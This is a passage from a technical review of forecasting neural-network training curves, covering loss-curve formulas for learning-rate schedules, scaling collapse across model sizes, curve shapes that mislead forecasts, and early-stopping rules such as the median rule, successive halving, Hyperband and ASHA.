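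| Step 60,000, with the rate lowered to zero | 2.741 | −0.069 | 2.672 |

Extending the power law from the stable phase would give a predicted final loss of 2.737, which is 0.065 too high. That is a large error for a language model. Researchers who compare optimizers routinely treat differences of about 0.01 as meaningful, according to Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*.

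Tissue and colleagues used only the two short runs to predict the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs on several other schedules, with an average error of about 0.2%. One of these schedules raised the learning rate again several times, which neither short run had done.

The formula also contradicted earlier research, which had found that a shape of final decay called 1-sqrt beat a cosine-shaped decay however long the decay phase was. The formula predicted that 1-sqrt would win if the decay took up 10% of the run but lose if it took up 50%. Both predictions proved correct when the group trained models for 50,000 steps.

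### Two refinements

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a flaw in how this formula treats sudden cuts. It implies that the benefit of a cut approaches its limit exponentially, but in their experiments the loss kept improving slowly for much longer. They replaced the exponential with a power law. If the learning rate drops from $\eta_A$ to $\eta_B$, the reduction in loss $x$ steps later is

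$$B\,(\eta_A-\eta_B)\left[1-\left(1+C\,\eta_B^{1-\gamma}\,x\right)^{-\beta}\right],$$

and the formula treats a gradual decay as many small cuts. $B$, $C$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the data.

For a model with 400 million parameters, this multi-power law had an average error of 0.0053 on schedules left out of the fit, compared with 0.0071 for the earlier formula. It was also more accurate for models with 25 million and 100 million parameters. The differences are small, and both formulas are accurate enough for many purposes.

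Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, started from theory instead. They analysed a regression problem simple enough to work out mathematically how noisy training steps affect the loss. Their functional scaling law splits the loss into three parts:

$$L_k = L_\infty + S(t_k) + \sum_{j=0}^{k} K(t_k-t_j)\,\eta_j^2.$$

Here $t_k$ is the sum of the learning rates up to step $k$, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. $S$ is the part of the task the model has yet to learn, which shrinks during training. The last term is the noise, to which each step adds in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and $K$ describes how quickly that noise fades. When the learning rate falls, little new noise enters while the old noise continues to fade, so the loss drops. In the theory, $K$ falls as a power law, which agrees with the slow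 improvement that Luo's group observed.

| Formula | Model sizes | Fitted on | Then predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with annealing | 594 million parameters | Constant and cosine, 20,000 steps | WSD, stepped cosine and cyclic schedules, among others, 60,000 steps |
| Multi-power law | 25, 100 and 400 million | Constant and cosine, 24,000 steps; a sudden cut to 30% of the peak, 16,000 steps | Constant and cosine, 72,000 steps; two WSD schedules, 24,000 steps; sudden cuts to 10% and 60%, 16,000 steps |
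| Functional scaling law | 400 million and 1 billion | Sudden cuts at 80% and 90% of the run, 20 billion tokens | Cosine and WSD, 20 billion tokens |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

These formulas use data efficiently because they are fitted to entire loss curves. Luo and colleagues predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step run from two 24,000-step runs. An ordinary scaling law, fitted to the final losses of six runs of about 15,000 to 72,000 steps, had more than three times the error and used about five times the compute.

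These formulas are better suited to choosing a learning rate schedule or estimating how much a longer run would help than to deciding which configuration to stop. The constants in the multi-power law change with the batch size (the amount of data per step), and Tissue's formula also assumes a fixed peak learning rate. A developer comparing two peak learning rates would need a separate fit for each.

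### Collapse: one curve for many model sizes

To forecast a large run from a small one, the developer needs to know how their curves are related. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a simple relationship. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the contents of small images. They then rescaled each loss curve as

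$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x)-L_0}{L(1)-L_0},$$

where $x$ is the completed share of training, $L(1)$ is the final loss and $L_0$ is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. The rescaled curves of all the models lay almost exactly on top of each other, which the group calls collapse.

When the schedule lowered the learning rate to zero, the rescaled curves of different models matched even more closely. For up to the last half of training, they differed by less than the random variation between repeated runs of the same model.

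The explanation begins with a constant learning rate. Suppose the loss above $L_0$ is the sum of a term that shrinks with training data, $t^{-\mu}$, and a term that shrinks with model size, $p^{-\nu}$, in suitable units. For any compute budget, the lowest loss comes from balancing data and model size so that the first term ends up at a fixed multiple $r$ of the second. The rescaled curve is then

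$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}.$$

The model size cancels out, so if $\mu$ is 0.35 and $r$ is 1, the loss above $L_0$ halfway through training is 1.14 times its final value for any model size. Qiu's group uses a model of training noise that broadly resembles the functional scaling law to explain why the curves still match when the learning rate changes during training.

### The conditions for collapse

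In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this under more realistic conditions, using about 600 training curves from language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The curves collapsed when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, number of training tokens per parameter and optimizer timescale.

Tokens per parameter matter because a model trained on more of them makes a larger share of its progress early. In the example above, training on ten times as many tokens per parameter lowers the halfway value from 1.14 to 1.08.

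The optimizer timescale depends on weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. This gradually erases old updates, so the weights are roughly a moving average of recent ones. The timescale $\tau$ is the length of that average as a share of the whole run:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\,w\,T} = \frac{B}{\eta\,w\,D},$$

where $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, $w$ the weight decay, $T$ the number of steps, $B$ the number of tokens per step and $D$ the total number of tokens. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the average covers about 10,000 steps. In a run of 50,000 steps, $\tau$ is 0.2.

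All these models also used a scaling method called μP or a variant of it, which adjusts the learning rate and initial weights to the size of the model. In a test on simpler networks, Qiu and colleagues found that the loss curves did not collapse when networks of every width used the same learning rate, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical.

Existing model families may not meet these conditions. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse onto a single curve, because tokens per parameter and timescale both vary with model size. Bergsma's group trained its own family, Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. At 80 tokens per parameter, the curves matched closely. At 234, the larger models' training loss fell below the shared curve late in the run, but their loss on held-out text did not. So training loss can be misleading even when a family meets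 all three conditions.

Qiu's derivation requires subtracting $L_0$ before rescaling, but Bergsma and colleagues got the best match by dividing each curve by its final loss, and they don't yet know why. The theory explains why loss curves for models of different sizes should have similar shapes, but the evidence for this simpler rescaling is empirical.

### Forecasting from a partial run

Simple division makes the forecast easy to calculate. Suppose a small model has finished training, and at 30% of its run its loss was 1.10 times its final loss. A large model with the same schedule, tokens per parameter and timescale is now at 30% and has a loss of 2.75. Its predicted final loss is

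$$\frac{2.75}{1.10} = 2.50.$$

In practice, Bergsma's group uses a whole stretch of the curve instead of a single point. The full procedure for choosing a hyperparameter is:

1. Work out the schedule, tokens per parameter and timescale for each setting.
2. Train a small model, with perhaps 100 million parameters, for each different combination of the three.
3. Divide each small model's curve by its final loss to get a reference curve.
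4. Train the large model part of the way at each setting.
5. For each partial curve, find the final loss that best aligns it with its reference curve.
6. Choose the setting with the lowest predicted final loss.

Suppose a second setting has a loss of 2.70 at the same point, but a different timescale, and its reference curve stands at 1.06. Its predicted final loss is 2.55, so the first setting should finish with the lower loss, although its loss is currently higher. If both settings had the same reference curve, the one with the lower current loss would always have the lower predicted final loss, and extrapolating would not change the choice.

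The forecast is not very sensitive to noise in the large run. A change of 0.01 in the current loss changes the forecast by only 0.009, whereas in the earlier power-law example the forecast changed by more than twice as much as the measurement. Errors in the reference curve matter more. If the correct ratio were 1.11 instead of 1.10, the forecast would drop to 2.48. To predict the final loss to within 0.01, the ratio has to be accurate to about 0.4%.

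Someone who already has many small runs may not need to train a new one for each combination of schedule, timescale and tokens per parameter. Bergsma's group fitted a formula that gives the shape of the reference curve from these three settings. They fitted it only to curves from models with 111 million parameters, but it closely matched the curves of a 3.3-billion-parameter model, which took about 1,000 times as much compute to train.

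### Tests on hyperparameter searches

The group tested these forecasts by searching for the best weight decay. This is a suitable test because changing the weight decay also changes the timescale, so the runs have different reference curves. The group compared the forecasts with the simpler rule of choosing the run with the lowest loss when training stops.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Share of training needed for a near-optimal choice | Choosing the current leader |
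|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 20 | 30% | Failed |
| 3.3 billion parameters | 30 | 10% | Worked at first |

In both cases, the setting with the lowest predicted loss ended with almost the same loss as the best setting. In a search over five settings, stopping all runs at 10% of training and finishing only the chosen one takes as much compute as 1.4 full runs, instead of five. Stopping at 30% takes as much as 2.2. These figures exclude the small reference models, which add little.

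The main weakness is the small number of tests. The group trained only five models with 3.3 billion parameters at 30 tokens per parameter, so that search had at most five settings to choose from. The method also predicts a single number with no estimate of uncertainty, so it can't give the chance that a run will beat the current best.

### Why the curves cross

In a search over batch sizes, the run with the lowest loss partway through training may not finish with the lowest loss. Developers usually keep the weight decay fixed in such a search, so the timescale $\tau$ grows in proportion to the batch size. When Bergsma's group ran the search this way, the rescaled curves crossed, and the loss in the middle of training predicted the final loss poorly.

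Runs with a short timescale average over fewer updates, which leaves more noise in the weights. As the learning rate falls, the averaging period gets longer and much of this noise disappears, so these runs improve a lot near the end. Runs with a long timescale have less noise to remove and make more of their progress earlier.

The group then repeated the search but adjusted the weight decay to keep $\tau$ the same for every batch size. The runs stayed in the same order throughout, and the best batch size was clear after 25% of training. A developer can therefore sometimes avoid forecasting by designing the search this way. It doesn't always work, because the best $\tau$ may change above a certain batch size.

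### Using the reference curve to find a fault

A run that departs from its reference curve may have something wrong with it. When Bergsma's group first trained its 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model, the loss began to rise visibly only after 90% of training. Comparison with the rescaled curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at about 60%.

This timing helped to identify the cause, because the 60% mark coincided with a restart of the job on a different allocation of computing resources. Without that clue, the group might have looked for repeated text late in the training data. After further tests, the group traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss, which occurred only when the software split the data into batches of certain sizes. They fixed the code and restarted from a point before the error, and the run then followed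 the reference curve closely.

The final loss is still unknown during this kind of monitoring, so the group estimated it by aligning the stretch between 25% and 50% of training with the smaller model's curve. A fault already present in that stretch would distort the estimate and be harder to detect. Forecasts can be distorted in the same way, because a temporary spike in the loss can push a partial curve away from its reference.

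### Effective learning rate

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for why some runs start slowly and finish ahead. The effect of a training step depends on the size of the weights it changes, because the same step makes less difference to large weights than to small ones. The effective learning rate is therefore

$$\eta_k^{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta_k}{\lVert W_k\rVert},$$

where $\lVert W_k\rVert$ is the norm of a weight matrix at step $k$, which measures its overall size.

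To test whether this ratio determines the loss curve, the group trained models on very different learning-rate schedules and adjusted the weight norms so that the ratio always matched. Across 26 comparisons of models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the median gap between the loss curves was 0.0025. The runs in each comparison shared the same starting weights and data order. Changing either one in an otherwise identical run produced larger gaps, of 0.011 to 0.016.

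The match depends on the architecture. Removing one normalization step and fixing the scale factors of another increased the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.018. The group can't fully explain this.

Weight decay often makes the loss worse at first and better by the end. Without it, the weights keep growing, so the effective learning rate falls faster than the scheduled one. Weight decay limits this growth and keeps the effective rate higher, which helps the model learn more but also adds noise that hides the benefit until the learning rate comes down. A model trained without weight decay, but with a higher learning rate to compensate, had a loss curve within 0.005 of the weight-decay run's on average.

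Liu's group also used the effective rate in the functional scaling law. They fitted the law to four runs with and without weight decay, then applied it to two runs using Hyperball, a method that holds the weight norms fixed. The average error was 0.021 with the effective rate and 0.251 with the ordinary learning rate. Part of this difference arises because Hyperball also rescales each update, so its learning rate is not in the same units as that of the other runs. On four new runs without Hyperball, the effective rate reduced the error less, from 0.024 to 0.013.

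This version of the law isn't yet a complete forecasting method, because it needs the effective learning rate at every step as an input. That rate depends on the weight norms, and unless the developer controls them, a forecast made during the run would have to predict their future values too.

### From loss to task accuracy

A loss forecast doesn't directly measure how well a language model will perform tasks, which is what users care about. Tissue's group calls validation loss a reliable indicator of task performance, while Liu's group warns that two models with matching loss curves may perform differently on tasks. Loss is an average over every token in a text, but a task score may depend on only a few of them.

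Luo and colleagues used the multi-power law to search for the learning rate schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found resembled WSD and gave a final loss more than 0.02 lower than a cosine schedule. They then tested models trained on each schedule to measure how this small improvement in loss affected accuracy.

| Task | Cosine schedule | Optimized schedule | Change, percentage points |
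|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 46.54% | 48.71% | +2.17 |
| C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) | 48.44% | 50.30% | +1.86 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 52.71% | 53.79% | +1.08 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 37.12% | 37.74% | +0.62 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 43.56% | 44.09% | +0.53 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 65.13% | 65.07% | −0.06 |

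Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, so the lower loss came with better task performance overall. But the gains varied widely, and some changes are too small to mean much. RTE has only 277 test questions, so its gain amounts to three more correct answers. The drop on PIQA is a single question out of 1,838. One pair of schedules also isn't enough to establish a formula for converting loss into accuracy.

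Making a model larger doesn't improve its score on every task. The Celerity models' average score on seven tasks rose from 46.4% with 300 million parameters to 54.2% with 900 million, but their score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 52.8% to 47.9%. Both BoolQ scores are close to what guessing would give, so BoolQ is of little use for judging models of this size, even though their loss may be easy to predict.

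The training data can matter as much as the size. When Bergsma and colleagues trained the 900-million-parameter model on general text instead of Celerity's mix, which has more educational material and code, it did better on BoolQ (55.5%) but worse on difficult science questions (30.9% compared with 39.7%). Many developers also switch to specially selected data near the end of training. This can change the loss and the task scores differently, and a reference curve from a small model trained without the switch would not show either change.

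## Curve shapes that mislead the forecasts

Most forecasts assume that a model improves quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and never gets worse. Curves with other shapes can lead to wrong predictions, both from curve formulas and from methods that rely on past runs. The errors differ because each shape breaks a different assumption.

### Six difficult shapes

| Shape | What happens | Assumption it breaks |
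|---|---|---|
| Slow start | The run trails others early but finishes ahead | Runs keep their order |
| Inflection point | Gains shrink, then grow again | Each epoch adds less than the one before |
| Plateau, then a jump | Performance stands still for many epochs, then suddenly improves | A flat curve is close to its final value |
| Divergence | Performance collapses, sometimes for good | A run ends better than it began |
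| Reversal | Performance gets worse and may or may not recover | More training never hurts |
| Changing noise | Measurements scatter more at some stages than at others | Noise is equally strong at every epoch |

On a loss curve, the jump is a sudden drop and the reversal is a rise after a fall.

Slow starts mislead successive halving, but a curve formula can handle them if the slow run is already improving faster than the others. Inflection points where a curve levels off and then speeds up again are harder, and neither the MMF nor the Janoschek formula can fit them. Curves of this shape made LC-PFN fail on NAS-Bench-201.

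More data from a plateau can make a wrong forecast more confident. Suppose a run stays at 60% accuracy from epoch 10 to epoch 30 and later jumps to 75%. If single measurements scatter by 1 percentage point, averaging five of them gives the plateau's accuracy to within about 0.4 points, and averaging twenty gives it to within about 0.2. In both cases, a formula that treats the plateau as the run's final accuracy is 15 points too low. A developer can foresee a jump caused by a planned cut in the learning rate, but other jumps may come without warning.

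A forecast that misses a divergence only wastes some computing time. In a joint model, a diverged run can do more harm afterwards by lowering the forecasts for similar configurations. Some priors, such as ICICLE's, include divergence. A decline after the best epoch does no harm if the developer saves the model from that epoch. A temporary decline is more of a problem because it lowers the ceiling of a fitted formula.

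If noise varies during training, a model can misjudge a run's chance of beating the record even when its central forecast is right. Suppose a run is correctly forecast to finish at 0.74 and the record is 0.75. If measurements near the end have a standard deviation of 0.005, the run has about a 2% chance of beating the record. A model that estimates one noise level from the whole curve, including the noisier early part, might use 0.02 instead and put the chance at 31%. A rule that stops runs with less than a 5% chance would then let this run continue, even though its actual chance is below the threshold.

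### Good runs that start badly

Choi, Cho and Rhee gave an early warning about such curves in a 2018 conference paper, *On the Difficulty of DNN Hyperparameter Optimization Using Learning Curve Prediction*. Adriaensen and colleagues cite it for the point that some curves are chaotic and intrinsically difficult to predict. They consider this one reason extrapolation had not become common in practice, and widely used search methods still relied on the crude assumption that curves mostly don't cross.

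A year later, the same research group showed how this can affect a search. In *DEEP-BO for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Networks*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2019) recorded the curves of 20,000 configurations of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, each trained for up to 50 epochs. Some used batch normalization (which rescales the values passing between layers), some used dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), and some used neither. Among the 200 best curves, those with batch normalization were the worst group in the first quarter of training and much better than the others in the last quarter. All ten of the best configurations used batch normalization. Cho and colleagues connect this result to the conjectures in the 2018 paper.

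They then tested how often different searches matched the accuracy of the top ten configurations within six hours on one processor. BOHB, which starts dropping runs after very few epochs, never matched it in 100 attempts. A Bayesian search that trained every run to the end succeeded 53% of the time. Their own method, which does not stop any run before its halfway point, succeeded 80% of the time.

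These searches also differ in how they choose configurations, so the gap isn't all due to early stopping. The tests with six processors and a one-hour limit allow a closer comparison. In those tests, a standard Bayesian search succeeded in 32% of attempts without early stopping and in 50% with the median stopping rule. This rule ends a run if its best result so far is below the median of earlier runs' average results up to that epoch. A fairly lenient rule therefore helped even on this task, where early performance was misleading. The danger is stopping too early or too strictly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-fidelity Optimization with a Recurring Learning Rate for Hyperparameter Tuning*, likewise warn that early termination often leads to a sub-optimal choice when tuning convolutional networks.

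### How often curves misbehave

The best statistics on odd curve shapes come from *LCDB 1.1*, presented at NeurIPS 2025. The database covers 32 learning algorithms on 265 tabular data sets. Its curves plot error rate against data-set size, not training time, and each point is an average over 25 repeats with different splits of the data.

The researchers call a curve well-behaved if it is monotone, meaning that more data never increases the error, and convex, meaning that each additional example helps less than the one before. To test the first property, they find the largest increase in error between any smaller and any larger training set:

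$$\varepsilon_{\text{mono}} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{i<j}\bigl[C(n_j)-C(n_i)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $C(n)$ is the average error with $n$ examples. To test convexity, they draw a straight line between two points and check whether the curve rises above it. Suppose the error is 0.40 with 100 examples, 0.38 with 200 and 0.20 with 400. The line from the first point to the last passes through 0.333 at 200 examples, so the curve is 0.047 above it. This curve is monotone but not convex, because most of the improvement comes late.

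Noise alone would produce some violations, so the researchers check the largest one with a t-test across the 25 repeats. They also correct for searching many pairs of points. A curve with 50 points has 1,225 pairs, so the p-value has to be below about 0.00004 instead of the usual 0.05. The convexity test compares three points at a time and is stricter still.

On 72 carefully chosen data sets, 9.9% of curves were significantly non-monotone, 11.5% were significantly non-convex, and 14.9% were at least one of the two. Across all 265 data sets, the share with at least one of these violations was 15.4%. An earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many points per curve, gave only 8.1%. Up to 5% of curves could be false positives, but the statistical correction is also strict enough to miss real violations. A slightly milder correction raised the total to 19%.

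A few learners produce most of the odd curves. The table shows the shares for all 265 data sets, without rescaling the input features.

| Learner | Share not well-behaved | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet, a neural network for tables | 74.3% | Sudden improvements |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | Error rises and doesn't recover |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | Error rises to a peak, then falls |
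| Fully connected neural network | 27.9% | Sudden improvements, some peaks |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | |
| Random forest | 3.0% | |
| CatBoost, a method based on decision trees | 1.5% | |

The overall 15% therefore depends heavily on which learners the database includes. On the 72 chosen data sets, standardizing the input features cut the share of ill-behaved curves for fully connected networks from 29.2% to 6.9%, but the sigmoid support vector machine still had ill-behaved curves on 47.2% of the data sets. All learners used default settings, so the study doesn't show whether tuning would remove the problem.

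The researchers measured the harm in two ways. First, they fitted the four-parameter power law to each curve, leaving out flat curves because those are too easy to fit. The typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones, and also for non-convex curves as for convex ones. MMF and Weibull gave similar results. These errors are for the points used in the fit, so they show that the formulas can't fit such curves well, but they don't measure forecast error.

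Second, they ran successive halving on two groups of five learners, using more training data in each round. In the group whose curves rarely crossed, it almost always chose the best or second-best learner. In the group whose curves often crossed, it did so less often, and the final error was further from the best available. Well-behaved curves can also cross, so this experiment tests the effect of crossing rather than of odd shapes.

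### What carries over to training time

The 15% figure doesn't apply to curves over training time. Many of the 32 learners, such as decision trees, don't train in epochs. Some of the causes also depend on the size of the data set. Linear discriminant analysis peaks when there are about as many training examples as features, and neither number changes during an ordinary training run. Some of the neural network's peaks come from how the training set divides into batches.

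The curves also differ statistically. Each point in the database is an average over 25 separate models, so a bad result at one size has no effect on the next. A training run is usually a single noisy curve, and each epoch starts from the previous epoch's weights, so a collapse can spoil the rest of the run.

The test would work on training curves if someone repeated each run with several random seeds. Both kinds of harm should also occur with training curves. A formula whose curve can only improve and flatten can't fit a peak, whatever the horizontal axis shows, and successive halving can drop the eventual winner whenever curves cross.

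### Forecasting odd shapes from real curves

A group at Delft University of Technology responded to the problem by replacing the formulas with recorded curves. The method from Turan, Tax and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Learning Curves*, is a form of regression with an exact solution, not a neural network. It also forecasts performance against data-set size:

1. Find the 100 past curves whose first part is most similar to the partial curve.
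2. Calculate their average, $\mu$, and their principal components, $\psi_j$, which are the main ways in which they differ from that average.
3. Fit a combination of these to the observed points, and read off its value at the target size.

The fitted curve is

$$\hat{y}(n) = \mu(n) + \sum_{j} \beta_j\,\psi_j(n) + \sum_{i} \alpha_i\,K(n,n_i).$$

The last term is a smooth correction for what the past curves can't explain. $K$ measures how close $n$ is to each observed size $n_i$, and a penalty keeps the weights $\alpha_i$ small. Without this term, the forecast has the same form as in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, but is a single number with no estimate of uncertainty.

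Turan's group tested the method on 11,240 curves from artificial problems, some chosen because they produce dips and zigzags. The task was to predict the error with 100 training examples. The table shows average ranks among six methods, where 1 is best. It omits the other three methods, which were versions of a power law with zero, one or two extra bends.

| Method | Classification: 10 points seen | 25 | 50 | Regression: 10 points seen | 25 | 50 |
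|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past curves | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MMF | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Weibull | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The advantage was large on problems designed to make the error rise with more data. On a simple problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points, the Weibull (1.8) and MMF (1.9) formulas ranked better than the past curves (2.2). The more flexible power laws with extra bends ranked below MMF and Weibull in nearly every test, and adding bends made almost no difference.

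The test favours methods that use past curves, because the group generated the database by varying the settings of a small number of models and problems, so most test curves probably resembled some of the past ones. The group also removed 9% of the test curves because at least one method gave a wildly wrong fit. A simpler method, which only rescales the similar past curves and averages them, came close on classification, with an average rank of 1.55 against 1.45 in a direct comparison on 25 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having similar curves rather than from the regression.

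### How the two approaches err

Turan's group also ran their method with the 100 least similar past curves instead of the most similar. On classification, this version did worse than any of the formulas and almost always came last, with an average rank between 5.7 and 5.8 out of six.

Networks trained on real curves have the same weakness. In *The Effect of Domain Shift on Learning Curve Extrapolation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Soeters (2025) trained versions of LC-PFN on curves from one type of learner and found that their predictions were significantly less accurate on curves from another. One remedy, described in *Context-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, is to give the network the learner's identity and training-set performance along with the partial curve. This network produced more accurate forecasts and better estimates of uncertainty on the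 LCDB 1.1 curves.

A formula-based prior doesn't depend on a stock of similar runs, but it makes the same mistakes everywhere. LC-PFN's prior rules out underlying curves that end no higher than they began, and observing part of a curve can't change that. Drawing curves from the prior and checking which shapes never appear can reveal this kind of error in advance. A prior can also allow a shape but give it far too little probability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) applied LC-PFN, without retraining, to language models' accuracy on individual tasks. LC-PFN's errors shrank as it saw more of each curve, but they started higher than those of a network trained for this purpose.

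Adding a missing shape to the simulation may not be enough, because its frequency also matters. Suppose half of the runs that look flat at epoch 20 on some task climb later. If only 2% of the simulated curves that look flat at that point do so, the forecast gives each flat run about a 2% chance of climbing, and a rule that stops runs with less than a 5% chance stops them all. A joint model such as FT-PFN could correct the forecast during the search, but only if some of the flat runs continue long enough to climb.

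Past runs on the same task can show roughly how common late jumps are, unless the jumps are rare. If 1% of runs have a late jump, there is a 37% chance that a collection of 100 runs contains none. Early stopping makes late jumps even more likely to be missing from the data, because a search that stops every run at a plateau never records a jump that would have come after it.

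## Rules for stopping a run, and whether forecasts improve them

A stopping rule can err by stopping a run that would have beaten the best result so far, or by continuing one that would not. Forecasting is worthwhile only if these errors do less harm overall than they would under simple rules.

### What each mistake costs

Continuing a poor run wastes at most the rest of that run. If a search has a budget of 1,000 epochs and a 50-epoch run looks poor at epoch 10, finishing it takes another 40 epochs, or 4% of the budget. Stopping the run that would have ended best loses the difference between its final performance and that of the best run the search does finish. This loss may be tiny if another run is nearly as good, or large if good configurations are rare. Nobody can observe it, because the stopped run never finishes.

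A sensible stopping threshold depends on how else the search could use the remaining epochs. In a random search where 19 runs of 50 epochs have finished, the next run has a 1 in 20 chance of being the best so far. That is roughly a 4% chance for every 40 epochs. A run at epoch 10 has 40 epochs left, so it is worth continuing if its own chance of setting a record is higher than that. At epoch 45, with only 5 epochs left, the threshold is 0.5%. A fixed threshold of 5%, like the one Domhan's group used, is therefore too strict for runs that have almost finished. The calculation is rough because it ignores how much a new record would improve on the old one. It also ignores that the search can stop new runs early, which reduces the average number of epochs they use and raises the threshold.

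### Why the stated uncertainty matters

If a run is forecast to score 0.75 and the best earlier run scored 0.78, it has a 2.3% chance of beating that run when the forecast's standard deviation is 0.015, and a 15.9% chance when it is 0.03. A rule that stops runs with less than a 5% chance would stop this one in the first case and continue it in the second.

If a model's estimate of the size of its errors is too large or too small, the threshold effectively changes. In the table, the true standard deviation of the errors is always 0.03, but the model's estimate is different.

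| Reported standard deviation | The rule stops runs forecast to miss the record by more than | Real chance of winning at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 21% |
| 0.03 | 0.049 | 5% |
| 0.06 | 0.099 | 0.05% |

If a forecast's errors are twice as large as reported, a developer who chose a 5% threshold will stop runs that have up to a one in five chance of winning. If the errors are half as large as reported, the rule will stop almost nothing and save little time. Domhan's early forecasts were overconfident, meaning their errors were larger than reported, but they also tended to be too high, which gave good runs some protection from being stopped.

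### Patience and the median rule

Patience rules end a run after a set number of epochs without improvement. They don't compare runs, so crossing curves don't affect them. But they assume that a run that has stopped improving won't improve again, which is wrong for curves that plateau and then improve, such as those in NAS-Bench-201.

The median stopping rule does compare runs. Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017), in *Google Vizier*, describe it as one of two stopping rules in Google's internal tuning service. At step $s$, it stops a run whose best result so far is worse than the median of

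$$\bar{y}^{(i)}_{1:s} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{t=1}^{s} y^{(i)}_t,$$

the average performance of each finished run $i$ up to the same step.

Averaging makes the rule lenient, because the average includes the poor results from the start of training. Suppose three finished runs had these accuracies in their first four epochs:

| Run | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
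| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The median of the averages is 0.55. A new run that reaches 0.56 at epoch 4 continues, although all three finished runs were ahead of it at that epoch. The rule therefore keeps many of the runs that start behind and later overtake others, and stops only those that start very badly.

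Golovin and colleagues tested the median stopping rule on several problems, including an image classifier with 16 hyperparameters and a language model with 12. With the rule, random search was two to three times faster and always found the best run. They also replayed a large set of finished runs in random orders, and the rule almost never stopped the run that had finished best.

Vizier's other rule does use a forecast. A Gaussian process compares the partial curve with the curves of finished runs, and the rule stops a run if its predicted chance of beating the best result so far is low enough. In tests on deep networks, searches with this rule used about half as many CPU-hours as searches without it and found results of similar quality. That reduction is no larger than the median rule's, although Golovin and colleagues don't report a direct comparison. One practical advantage of the forecast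 is that it still works when the curve tracks a different quantity from the one the developer wants to optimize, as long as one predicts the other.

### Successive halving

Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best fraction and trains those further. Despite the name, it often keeps a third or a quarter instead of half. The table shows an invented search that starts with nine configurations and keeps the top third at each cut.

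| Configuration | Accuracy after 1 epoch | After 3 epochs | After 9 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.60 | |
| B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.58 | |
| D | 0.43 | | |
| E to I | 0.10 to 0.40 | | |

The first cut leaves A, B and C. They each train for two more epochs, then only B continues, for another six. The search takes 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 epochs, compared with 81 for training all nine configurations to the end.

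B overtook A between the first and third epochs, which did no harm because both had survived the first cut. The rule finds the best configuration as long as that configuration is in the top third at every cut. If D would have reached 0.75 by epoch 9, the search discarded its best configuration because D was 0.02 behind C after one epoch.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Hyperband* when such a cut is safe. Suppose two runs will finish with losses of 0.30 and 0.34. Once each run's current loss is certain to be within 0.02 of its final loss, which is half the gap between the two final losses, the better run must be ahead. Runs therefore need more training before a cut if their final losses are close together, or if their losses converge slowly or erratically.

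Nobody knows these distances in advance, so Hyperband tries several schedules. If a full run takes 81 epochs and each cut keeps a third of the configurations, the most aggressive schedule starts with 81 configurations and makes its first cut after one epoch. The others start with 27 configurations and a first cut after 3 epochs, 9 with a first cut after 9, and 6 with a first cut after 27. A final group of five trains without any cuts. This protects configurations that improve late, but it uses compute on cautious schedules that may be unnecessary. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network to recognize digits, the second most aggressive schedule worked best, and Hyperband did nearly as well.

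### Many workers at once

Successive halving wastes time when many processors share a search, because every run has to reach the cutoff before any can continue. ASHA, introduced in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), removes this wait by advancing a run as soon as it is in the top fraction of the runs that have reached the same point so far. If no run qualifies, the free processor starts a new configuration.

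ASHA advances some runs only because better ones haven't arrived yet. Li and colleagues expect the number of these mistakes to grow with the square root of the number of configurations, which gives about 20 mistakes among 400 configurations (5%) and 100 among 10,000 (1%). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, adds that the mistakes do little harm because configurations often keep a similar ranking from one cut to the next. If the ranking changes a lot, ASHA has the same weakness as successive halving.

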